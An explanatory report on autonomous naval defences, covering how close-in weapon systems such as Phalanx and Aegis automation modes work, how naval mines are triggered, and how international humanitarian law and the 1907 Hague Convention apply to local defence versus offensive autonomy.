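# Autonomous Naval Defences and the Line Between Local Defence and Offensive Autonomy

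## What autonomous weapons are, and what "local defence" means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have long used such weapons. A 1907 treaty already covered naval mines, explosive or torpedo-carrying devices that lie in the water until a passing vessel sets them off. Since about 1980, warships have also carried close-in weapon systems, short-range gun or missile mounts that detect, track and shoot at threats nearing the ship, if necessary without anyone approving each shot. The present dispute about autonomous weapons mostly concerns a more recent type, mobile strike weapons, which travel to an area, search it and attack what they find there. One way to settle the dispute is to treat close-in systems as "local" or "localised" defence, meaning automatic protection of a ship or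 place, at short range, against attacks on it, and to keep the strict limits for weapons that travel out to search for targets. Whether this distinction can hold depends first on what the terms cover.

### Selecting and engaging

The definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes strengthening the law of armed conflict. The 2026 version of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* uses "engage" to mean applying force to a target, and "without human intervention" to refer only to the period between activation and the strike. A weapon may use artificial intelligence, but a simple mechanism such as a spring and a detonator is enough to meet the definition. The ICRC therefore counts mines, close-in weapon systems, the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks,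 and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Loitering munitions are flying weapons that circle an area until they find a target to dive on, and only some models qualify because with others a person picks the target. Autonomy in other functions does not count. A missile that steers itself towards a target someone chose beforehand falls outside the definition, and so does software that recommends targets to a commander.

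Governments have not agreed on this or any other definition. They have argued about it since 2014 in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework of 128 countries that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. At a CCW conference in November 2026, Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the members will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

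Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions from states and international bodies, and whether a ship's gun counts as an autonomous weapon depends on which one is used. Britain's required a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction". France's required a total absence of human supervision, and France added that no such weapon yet existed. China's included the impossibility of stopping the weapon among its defining features. A gun that the crew can switch off meets none of these three definitions. Norway excluded "highly automatic" weapons already in service that work within tight limits of space and time, a category close to local defence.

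Taddeo and Blanchard object to the futuristic definitions because a state can renounce weapons nobody can build while it continues to develop the ones it can. The objection seems right, but the broad definition has the drawback of putting weapons navies regard as routine in the same class as weapons many governments want to ban. The CCW's group of governmental experts had nonetheless moved to a broad wording by December 2025. Under its *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft the group has since revised, a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator set the parameters of the target in advance.

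### Target profiles

An autonomous weapon selects a target more by matching a pattern than by making a choice. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, a processor or a mechanism compares the data with a stored pattern called the target profile, and the weapon fires if the two match. The profile may consist of a speed, a heat shape, a radar emission, a sound or a weight.

Richard Moyes gave an early full account in *Target profiles* (2019), written for the British non-profit Article 36. He sorts weapons by what the commander specifies. With an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, the commander specifies a "where and when" and judges that the intended target will be there. With a naval mine or a missile-defence system, the commander specifies a "what", and the sensors later determine the exact place and time within a limited area and period. Mines and missile defences therefore share a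 structure, although governments have placed many legal restrictions on mines and few on missile defences.

Phalanx, an American close-in gun, shows how spare a profile can be. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three checks that its control system runs on a radar contact:

- whether the distance to the ship is shrinking;
- whether the contact would hit the ship if it kept to its predicted path;
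- whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit, both of which the crew can adjust.

None of these checks establishes that the object is a missile. They establish that it moves as an attacking missile would.

A profile therefore never coincides exactly with the set of things the operators want to hit. Moyes gives the example of a landmine that goes off under a weight of ten kilograms, which a soldier, a farmer or a goat will all trigger. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms excludes all of them and leaves vehicles, including civilian ones. Narrowing a profile further makes the weapon miss real targets whose sensor readings fall slightly outside the pattern. There is still a risk of unintended engagement, the use of force against something the operators did not mean to attack. That risk depends as much on what else is in the area as on the profile. The ICRC compares a weapon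 that responds to the signature of one type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with a weapon that looks for the utility trucks an army has borrowed, which fleeing civilians may also be driving.

### Choosing, supervising, absent

Such weapons differ in how much control a person has over them. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages nothing else. A human-supervised autonomous weapon ("operator-supervised" in US policy, set out in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09) selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it in time. With the third kind, nobody is watching, or nobody can intervene. These three arrangements are usually described as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

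How much control the operator has often depends on a setting rather than on the hardware. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that its maker, DODAAM, designed to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM rebuilt the gun with all three modes. By the company's account, every customer had chosen the most restrictive one, in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. Air defence systems also have a mode in which an operator approves each launch and a mode in which the operator can only abort. Changing the mode can therefore turn a ship's semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one within a minute.

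The degree of human supervision also varies widely. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, militaries intend most defensive systems to fire on their own only when people would have too little time to respond. The same shortage of time limits supervision. An operator can keep the automatic mode off, or turn it off when something looks wrong, but may have only a few seconds to stop a particular mistaken shot. Active protection systems on tanks react in fractions of a second, which leaves the crew no time to stop a shot, so their only real control is whether the system is on.

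### How widespread they are

In a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. The technology goes back to the Mark 56, an American fire-control system from the Second World War, and the oldest model still in service in 2017 was a Soviet missile system from 1957. The count includes long-range land-based missiles as well as ships' guns, and some of the systems are ones SIPRI labelled "semi-automatic", so it does not give the number of navies with a gun that fires by itself.

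Other kinds of autonomous weapon were much rarer. The survey found three models of robotic sentry gun, and loitering weapons were the only "offensive" type known to find and engage targets by themselves. In 2017, then, "autonomous" and "defensive" described nearly the same weapons, which may partly explain why local defence looked like such a natural category.

Autonomous weapons have since become less closely tied to local defence. SIPRI (2026) says that armed forces now routinely use autonomous weapon systems in conflicts, but it does not update the figure of 89. The ICRC still finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the large exception. The ICRC also finds that armed forces are using autonomous weapons against more types of target and in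 more situations, and gives loitering munitions as the example.

### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules on which most of the legal argument turns.

Under the principle of distinction, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Warships, missiles and military radars qualify by nature because they are military in character. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A target profile that matched the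 bus while it carried soldiers would still match it afterwards, when attacking it would be unlawful.

The rule of **proportionality** prohibits launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge this beforehand, using the information available at the time.

**Precautions.** Those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

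All three rules apply to "attacks". The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets them out, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so a ship's gun that shoots at an incoming aircraft is attacking it in the legal sense. The Protocol covers war at sea only where the fighting may affect civilians on land, because its negotiators could not agree on wider coverage, but the three rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

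An autonomous weapon changes when people have to make these judgements, because the commander does not know which object will trigger a strike, or where or when. In the ICRC's view, the commander must therefore assess every strike that could follow when activating the weapon, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. States disagree on whether an attack begins at activation. The ICRC also holds that attackers may have to choose a weapon that leaves time to intervene over one that does not, if using it is feasible. A crew with seconds to stop a missile will seldom have such an alternative, but a commander who plans a strike the day before often will.

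### The five features of localised defence

"Localised defence" combines five properties: the purpose of stopping an attack, the type of target, the area covered, the time the weapon is active, and supervision. A ship's gun in automatic mode has all five in their most reassuring form, while other weapons have only some of them.

| Feature | Close-in gun on a ship, automatic mode | Naval mine | Autonomous strike drone |
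|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop an attack on the ship | Protect one's own waters or close the enemy's | Find and destroy enemy objects |
| Type of target | Incoming missiles and aircraft; on some mounts, small fast boats | Vessels that match the trigger | Whatever the profile describes, such as radars or vehicles |
| Area covered | Short radius around the ship, moving with it | Water around the place where it lies | A search area that may be far from the launcher |
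| Time active | As long as the crew leaves the mode on | Until it fires, fails or disables itself | Up to the limit of its flight |
| Supervision | Operator at a console can stop it | None after laying | Ranges from a live link to none |

Purpose is the hardest of the five to pin down, because it depends on the plans of the people who use the weapon. A mine laid outside one's own harbour can be physically identical to one laid outside the enemy's. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a set of invented cases for testing how the law applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems, includes "offensive mine warfare" among its eleven naval scenarios. Ships' combat systems are similarly ambiguous. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that Aegis, which links the radars and missiles of many American warships, can carry out both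 defensive and offensive missions, and that its fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship missiles.

A weapon can engage more types of target without any change of purpose. The naval Phalanx can fire at fast attack craft as well as missiles, while its land-based relative, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. A boat may have a crew and may be a fishing boat, so a gun that can fire at boats raises questions of distinction that hardly arise with one restricted to missiles.

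Air defence weapons differ in how large an area they protect. Phalanx protects the ship it is mounted on. Israel's Iron Dome can protect a city or a stretch of border, and the Russian S-400 can reportedly engage targets up to 250 kilometres away. All three are defensive in purpose, but a circle with a radius of 250 kilometres is too large to be called local and will usually contain airliners.

Time matters because the commander's judgement at activation becomes outdated. The ICRC points out that a relevant change is more likely the larger the area and the longer the operation. The 1907 treaty on submarine contact mines addressed this problem by requiring mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The drone in the table has less of this problem than the mine because it runs out of fuel.

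Supervision also depends on a connection between operator and weapon. On a ship, both are in the same hull. The link to a remote weapon can fail, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if that happens. Israel's Trophy, an active protection system, reportedly shuts down if it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with the operator. A strike drone could have the same rule, but a navy that buys drones to keep operating under enemy jamming has an obvious reason to leave it out.

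## How automatic ship defences work

On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet Styx missiles. Until then, fleets had prepared mainly for attacks by piloted aircraft, and few ships carried anything that could hit a small missile flying low over the water. One American response was Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own radars and computer, which entered service on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980. On NavWeaps, a reference site for naval guns, the former US sailor Bob Stoner explains step by step how Phalanx works. By 2007, the navies of 22 countries had received about 900 of the guns, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*.

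### From detection to cease-fire

Phalanx has two radars. The upper one turns 90 times a minute and detects an incoming missile at about ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres). It registers moving objects and filters out fixed ones, which helps near a coast. In trials in 1977, the gun distinguished small missile-like targets from nearby islands despite heavy jamming.

The computer then builds a track, a running record of the contact's position and movement, and checks the contact's range, heading and speed against the target profile. The heading test is looser than Boulanin and Verbruggen's wording suggests. In Stoner's version, which they drew on, the contact need only be able to manoeuvre into the ship, so an aircraft on course to pass close by might also qualify. Phalanx also does not use the identification signals that friendly military aircraft transmit, so a friendly jet that approaches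 at the wrong speed and angle fits the profile as well as a missile does.

At about five nautical miles, the computer ranks up to six threats and the second radar locks on to the most urgent. The gun opens fire when the missile is about 3,600 metres away, more than twice the gun's maximum effective range of 1,490 metres. This is partly because the missile keeps approaching while the shells are in flight. Shells leave the barrel at 1,113 metres per second, so the first would meet a missile flying at 900 metres per second about two kilometres from the ship, and somewhat closer in practice because shells slow down.

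An ordinary fire-control computer calculates where to aim, but wind, a worn barrel or a slightly misaligned mount all add error. At 1,500 metres, an error of one milliradian (about 0.06 of a degree) moves a shell 1.5 metres to the side, which is enough to miss an Exocet missile 35 centimetres across. Phalanx corrects its aim by measuring how far its shells miss. Its radar tracks both the outgoing shells and the target, the computer compares the two, and motors shift the gun until the stream of shells meets the target. This method, called closed-loop spotting, works whatever the cause of the error. Stoner writes that the third shell is usually on target. That seems optimistic, since a shell needs at least 1.3 seconds to cover 1,490 metres and a modern Phalanx fires about a hundred more in that time.

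The shells are solid metal penetrators with no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its skin so badly that the airflow tears it apart. The computer classes a target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if it abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat or stops firing. From 1988, a new version matched the length of each burst to the type of target to save ammunition. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the 1,550 rounds in the drum last about 20 seconds.

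### What the crew sets, and how it stops the gun

In automatic mode, Phalanx runs this whole sequence by itself. In manual mode, it runs the sequence up to a signal recommending fire, and an operator then fires the gun. The main control panel is in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, and a second panel is near the gun. Beforehand, the crew chooses the mode, loads the drum and can adjust the upper and lower speed limits. Mechanical stops and software keep the gun from firing into the ship's own structure. An operator can override the gun while it is firing and break off the engagement. Phalanx does not fire on standby, the mode it was in when Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in 1987.

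Early mounts had a crew of three. Later ones may need only one person at a monitoring station, plus at least two more to change the ammunition. The US Navy has been upgrading its guns to Block 1B, which adds an infrared sensor to deal with helicopters and small boats. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that operators can use the new control stations to identify a target visually before engaging it. Visual identification is more useful against helicopters and small boats than against missiles, because speed doesn't distinguish a hovering helicopter or a speedboat from harmless traffic.

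The US Navy adds written orders and physical safeguards to these settings. Training slides hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, advise captains to settle certain things in advance. *Battle Orders* covers the criteria for engaging and how much authority the officer on watch has to release weapons. *Weapon Posture 1* describes a state of readiness in which the firing devices are installed and the system may be set to engage automatically, but nothing can fire until operators take further steps.

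### Goalkeeper and SeaRAM

Goalkeeper, the Dutch counterpart of Phalanx, also puts radars and gun on a single mount. Its seven-barrelled gun fires 30-millimetre shells, which are heavier and do more damage than those of Phalanx. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that both guns normally run in the mode where the operator can only abort, because they are the last line of defence, but add that information on navies' actual rules is scarce.

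SeaRAM keeps the radar and infrared sensor of Phalanx and replaces the gun with a launcher for eleven Rolling Airframe Missiles. Kunstmann (2025) notes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, that the missiles have a longer range than the gun. They can hit targets roughly nine kilometres away, a distance that an attacker at 300 metres per second covers in 30 seconds. The missiles steer themselves after launch. An operator who notices a mistake can stop Phalanx in the middle of a burst, but cannot intervene once a SeaRAM missile has launched.

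### Aegis: rules written in advance

On American cruisers and destroyers, close-in weapons are the innermost layer of a defence built around the Aegis combat system, in service since 1983. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes how crews automate the system, drawing on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and a long interview with its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

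The core of Aegis is a computer named Command and Decision, and it follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. A doctrine statement pairs a kind of threat with a degree of automation. There are four settings:

- **Manual.** Sailors pick the track, work out the firing solution (the calculation the missile needs in order to reach its target) and fire.
- **Semi-Auto.** The computer produces part of the firing solution, and an operator decides whether to fire.
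- **Auto SM.** The computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still take a positive action before a missile leaves.
- **Auto-Special.** The system fires at any threat that meets the stated parameters unless someone stops it.

Only Auto-Special fires without a person deciding on each target. A crew can combine the settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

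Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the intelligence and the region, and recommends doctrine statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the statements in the real surroundings with the weapons disabled, to find out whether anything there would trigger a launch in peacetime. A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch makes the test safe by preventing voltage from reaching the missiles unless someone has turned the key. Only the captain may activate doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that power in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch.

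Scharre contrasts Aegis with the US Army's Patriot air defence system in 2003, whose operators chose among a few modes governed by rules others had written years before. Aegis crews write and test their own rules, so the automation carries out the captain's intentions more than the designers'. The contrast is fair, although it relies heavily on an officer's description of his own service, and the engagements Scharre watched were simulated. The crews' rules, called doctrine statements, are also still target profiles, however well the captain knows them.

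Crews rarely use Auto-Special. According to Galluch, a ship does not sail with any doctrine active unless the captain expects a fight. In the demonstration Scharre timed, the sailors identified a threat, decided and launched in well under a minute in manual mode, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. So a trained crew facing one or two missiles gains little from full automation and risks an accidental launch. Keeping doctrine off is also only a small disadvantage if the crew has warning, because they can activate a tested doctrine statement in seconds.

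The case for Auto-Special is saturation, the Navy's term for an attack with more threats than the crew can handle. A watch has ten or twelve people, and Galluch describes them controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles come in from several angles. Under that load, somebody will miss a missile. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, likewise says the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot are there to cope with raids too large for their operators. Work adds that both systems can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. In Scharre's demonstration, the key was still off even with Auto-Special active, so no missile could have launched.

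In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a US Navy commander, challenges this restraint with a hypothetical attack. A destroyer passes close to Fiery Cross Reef in the South China Sea with Aegis set to need an operator's permission, and missiles travelling at three times the speed of sound hit it less than five seconds after the general alarm. Montgomery argues that policymakers' assumptions about how much time people will have are outdated, but also acknowledges that a ship's accidental shot in those waters might look to China like an attack and start a conflict. Galluch's practice works if the captain can tell that a fight is coming, but in Montgomery's scenario the captain cannot. Keeping Auto-Special permanently active to cover such attacks would expose every passing aircraft to the risk of a mistake.

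### How much time a crew has

The curvature of the Earth sets the limit. Radar waves travel almost straight, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden below the horizon until it is fairly close. If the antenna stands *h₁* metres above the water and the missile flies at *h₂* metres, the radar can detect it at a distance, in kilometres, of about

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h₁* + √*h₂*)

The first term is the distance from the antenna to the horizon, and the second is the distance from the horizon to the missile. The constant comes from the formula for the distance to the horizon from a height *h*, √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Engineers increase *R* by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the range is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres.

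The table gives the time left before impact at each stage, for a missile just below the speed of sound and for one at nearly three times that speed.

| Stage | Distance from ship | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile clears the radar horizon | 27.6 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| Phalanx search radar detects it | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Phalanx ranks it as a threat | 9.1 km | 30 s | 10 s |
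| Phalanx opens fire | 3.6 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Missile enters the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | Under 2 s |

These are favourable figures, since they assume that the ship's main radar detects the missile the moment it appears.

People use up much of this time. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) simulates the air-defence team of an Aegis cruiser, drawing on interviews with five experts. Its simulated decision-makers take up to 10, 20 or 30 seconds to decide, depending on whether they are aggressive, balanced or cautious. These times are plausible modelling choices, not measurements. Against the slower missile, even a cautious officer who takes the full 30 seconds has a minute to spare. Against the faster one, the same officer decides about a second before impact, and a balanced officer who takes 20 seconds decides when the missile is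 less than ten kilometres away. The simulated team also has to detect and classify the contact and pass messages between several people.

Delay also leaves the ship without time for a second pair of shots. In the simulation a ship can fire two missiles at a target and then two more if those fail, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting. If the shots are independent, an attacker has a 9 per cent chance of getting through one pair and a 0.8 per cent chance of getting through two. Against ten attackers, the chance that at least one gets past these missiles is about 8 per cent when the crew has time for both pairs and about 61 per cent when it has time for only one. Real hit rates are secret and misses probably tend to occur together, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they show how much a few seconds matter.

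Whether a person can approve each shot from a close-in gun therefore depends on when the approval happens. Once the missile is within effective range, the operator has only two to five seconds, which is too short to examine anything. The approach gives the operator longer. Phalanx takes about 50 seconds from detection to opening fire with the slower missile and about 17 with the faster one, and manual mode already lets an operator use that interval. An operator can manage one subsonic missile this way, but not several at once or a few supersonic ones.

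Ozkan and colleagues model the identification of a contact as a weighted sum of six factors, including speed, altitude and point of origin. The thresholds for each classification draw on experts' advice and naval usage, and they fall as the alert level rises, so a contact that scores 480 counts as neutral at the lowest level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. If the model is at all accurate, operators with only seconds to decide apply something close to a target profile of their own. Their advantage over the computer is information from outside the radar track, such as a reply to a radio warning, which takes time to obtain.

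Any meaningful human decision therefore has to come earlier, when the captain chooses the mode, the speed limits and the time to activate the defences. Navies can also gain time by raising the radar. By the same formula, an aircraft at 3,000 metres can detect the sea-skimming missile at about 235 kilometres, which leaves more than four minutes even at 900 metres per second.

### Drones and current upgrades

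Many attack drones fly far more slowly than missiles. A drone flying 5 metres above the sea at 50 metres per second takes about nine minutes to travel from the radar horizon to the ship, and 30 seconds to cover the last 1.5 kilometres, so a person has time to approve the shot. The difficulty is the number of drones. If each one takes 150 rounds, or two seconds of fire, a full drum is enough for ten. Reloading takes up to five minutes, in which the remaining drones can fly 15 kilometres. A raid of 30 would empty the gun whether a sailor or a computer fired it, so automatic fire alone does not solve the problem.

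Slow targets also make the profile less selective. A minimum speed high enough to exclude helicopters and light aircraft will exclude many drones too, and lowering it to include the drones lets the helicopters back in. The operator then has to tell them apart on the infrared picture, a job the speed filter does when the targets are missiles. The case for automatic fire is stronger against supersonic missiles, where a person can contribute less, than against a lone drone. A captain who faces both at once needs different rules for each. Aegis doctrine allows this, but a gun with a single mode switch can't apply two sets of rules.

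Upgrades address the ammunition problem more directly than the identification problem. Kunstmann reports that the US Navy has adapted Phalanx as a platform for laser weapons. A laser uses the ship's electricity instead of shells from a drum, but it must hold its beam on each drone for several seconds before moving to the next.

Kunstmann also describes work to connect Phalanx upgrades with Aegis so that the gun coordinates with the ship's other defences. The first versions had their own radar and no link to a ship's self-defence system, so a false track in the main system did not pass to the gun. Closer integration would help a crew divide a swarm among its weapons, but if the gun takes its targets from shared tracking data, one error could affect several weapons at once.

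According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, a destroyer with the new Baseline 10 version of the Aegis software took part in a live-fire test in March 2024 that combined defence against ballistic missiles with defence against aircraft and cruise missiles. The Navy expects its operational assessment of Baseline 10 to run through fiscal year 2028.

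## Naval mines: fixed weapons that attack without supervision

A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic can switch it back a minute later, but whoever lays a naval mine makes a similar decision once, for weeks or months, and usually cannot see what happens afterwards. NATO defines naval mines as explosive devices in the water or the seabed that are meant to damage ships or deter them from entering an area. A minefield can therefore succeed without sinking anything. Deterrence is the more common aim, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop that the London think tank held with the Royal Navy and the US Naval War College.

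### What sets a mine off

The oldest type, the contact mine, explodes when a hull strikes it. The classic design is a buoyant case held below the surface by a cable, with soft lead horns sticking out of it. When a hull bends a horn, a glass tube inside breaks, acid runs into a battery, and the current fires the detonator. The length of the cable acts as a crude filter, because a mine five metres down will miss a small fishing boat. But a destroyer draws less than ten metres and a laden supertanker about twenty, so a mine shallow enough to hit the destroyer will also hit the tanker.

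Chatham House sorts mines by where they lie and how they work. Any of the types below could carry a receiver that lets the owner switch the mine off and on with coded sound signals, but navies rarely fit one to moored or drifting mines.

| Type | Position | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Moored | On a cable below the surface, typically where the sea is less than 200 m deep | Contact |
| Drifting | Wherever wind and current take it | Contact |
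| Bottom | On the seabed, normally less than 200 m down | Magnetic, electric, acoustic or pressure signature |
| Submarine-launched mobile | On the seabed, after a torpedo carries it into a harbour or river | As for bottom mines |
| Rising | Moored to the seabed, as deep as 2,000 m | Sensors set for particular targets, usually submarines |

Bottom mines are influence mines, which need no collision. They fire when a passing ship disturbs its surroundings in a way that matches their settings. A magnetic sensor registers the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and an acoustic sensor picks up propellers and engines. A pressure sensor registers the slight drop in pressure beneath a moving ship, where the water has to speed up to get past the hull. Bernoulli's equation gives the size of the drop:

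Δ*p* = ½*ρ*(*u*² − *v*²)

Here *ρ* is the density of seawater, *v* the speed of the ship and *u* the speed of the water under the keel, measured from the ship. Suppose a ship moves at 8 metres per second (about 16 knots) and the water beneath it flows 2 per cent faster than that. The pressure then falls by about 1,300 pascals, equivalent to 13 centimetres of water. Ocean swell can have the same effect, so the mine must also measure how long the drop lasts. A ship 200 metres long takes 25 seconds to pass at that speed, much longer than the trough of a wave does. The drop grows with the square of the speed, so halving the ship's speed cuts it to a quarter.

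Designers often combine sensors because a minesweeper's towed noisemaker or electric cable imitates only a ship's sound or magnetic field. An arming delay also makes mines harder to clear by keeping them inert for hours or days after laying. So does a ship counter, which lets a set number of matching ships pass before the mine fires at the next. With the counter at five, a minesweeper must imitate a ship six times over the same spot, and five merchant ships can pass safely before the sixth is hit.

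An influence mine can be more selective than a contact mine because its settings can exclude ships that are too small or too quiet. However, navies demagnetise and quieten their warships to avoid triggering these mines, and merchant owners rarely do. A mine sensitive enough to detect a frigate treated this way will usually respond to a freighter as well.

### CAPTOR and Hammerhead

Some rising mines release a homing torpedo. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo") entered service in 1979 for use against Soviet submarines and left service in the early 2000s. A capsule containing a lightweight Mark 46 torpedo floated above an anchor in water up to about 900 metres deep. The mine screened out surface ships. When its hydrophones picked up the sound of a submarine, it sent out sonar pulses to measure the distance. If the submarine was close enough, the capsule opened and released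 the torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar.

Published estimates put CAPTOR's detection radius at about a kilometre and its working life at up to several months. An ordinary bottom mine has to explode much closer to its target. If a bottom mine is effective within 50 metres, CAPTOR covered 400 times the area, and its torpedo could chase a submarine for several kilometres beyond that area. Public descriptions mention no link to a crew and no way to call the weapon off, so the main limit on when it could attack was its battery life.

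Hammerhead, the planned successor, puts the newer Mark 54 torpedo in a similar capsule, and the US Navy intends to lay it from an uncrewed submarine. The Navy has published little about Hammerhead's range or endurance, or about whether operators could disarm it remotely. Remote disarming would bring it closer to supervision, but operators would still need a way to know when to disarm it.

CAPTOR had a much longer range than other mines, but it probably endangered civilians less because it was designed to attack submarines, and nearly all submarines in deep water belong to navies. The remaining danger was to friendly and neutral submarines. A contact mine in a shipping lane has almost no range but threatens every passing merchant ship. A weapon's range is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless one also knows what its sensors respond to and what else is nearby.

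### Why mines are the hard case

Mines have two of the features that make local defence sound safe. They stay where someone puts them, and navies often lay them to protect their own ports. But their target profile differs from that of a ship's gun such as Phalanx, which fires at objects that approach the ship as an attacking missile would, and so responds to something like hostile behaviour. A mine attacks a ship for being there, so a merchant captain gains no protection by holding a steady course.

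A moored mine may not stay in place, since a storm can break its mooring. A fixed position also doesn't make a mine defensive, as navies developed submarine-launched mines for use in the enemy's inner harbours and dockyards. A naval gun's crew is aboard the same ship as the gun, while the people responsible for a minefield may have only a chart and a date.

Because nobody can stop a mine in time, other ships need to be able to avoid it. Warnings therefore partly replace the supervision that a gun would have, and much of the law of naval mines concerns who must warn whom.

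### The five rules of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two sides laid thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports, which damaged merchant shipping during the war and after it. The leading naval powers then wanted a ban, above all on unanchored mines, while weaker navies wanted to keep a cheap weapon. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, the only treaty specifically on naval mines, was the compromise. Its five substantive articles, which Letts (2017), in *Naval mines*, reproduces in full, contain these rules:

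1. Belligerents may not lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the layer loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss.
2. Nobody may lay contact mines off the enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping".
3. Belligerents who use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines cease to be under surveillance, the layer must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.
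4. Neutral states that mine their own coasts must follow the same rules and warn shipowners in advance.
5. After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines. It must also tell the other side where it laid anchored mines off that side's coast, and each side then clears its own waters.

The third rule treats surveillance as the normal condition and a warning as its substitute, which is a more demanding starting point than modern practice suggests. The treaty's wording also leaves loopholes. A state can nearly always name some military purpose besides intercepting trade, and "as soon as military exigencies permit" lets the state that laid the mines decide when to warn. The rule on torpedoes would seem to apply to the torpedo that CAPTOR released, although the drafters did not have such a hybrid weapon in mind.

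Only 28 states ratified the convention, and it applies only if every belligerent is a party. Chatham House nonetheless treats it as customary law. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, disagrees in part, noting that Russia and Spain never joined and that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has discussed the convention at least twice without calling it customary. Plotnikov argues that the customary law consists of the general principles behind the treaty, such as distinction and precautions. This seems the more careful reading. On that reading, a state outside the treaty must still avoid indiscriminate mining, but the one-hour limit may not bind it.

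### Influence mines and the later manuals

The convention's rules on mines apply only to "automatic contact mines". Read literally, they exclude all magnetic, acoustic and pressure mines. The legal scholar Steven Haines, quoted by Plotnikov, concludes that only a new treaty could extend the rules to them. Sweden proposed a protocol on naval mines to the CCW, but it attracted little support, Letts records, although states have accepted far stricter treaties on landmines.

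Military manuals have narrowed the gap. The San Remo Manual (1994), an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, repeats most of the 1907 rules without limiting them to contact mines. Plotnikov finds that the British, New Zealand and Norwegian manuals cover all mines, the French manual is ambiguous, and the German one does not address the question. No manual in the survey excludes influence mines from the rules. This is reasonable evidence of a common position, but manuals are instructions to a state's own forces and often do not acknowledge a legal obligation.

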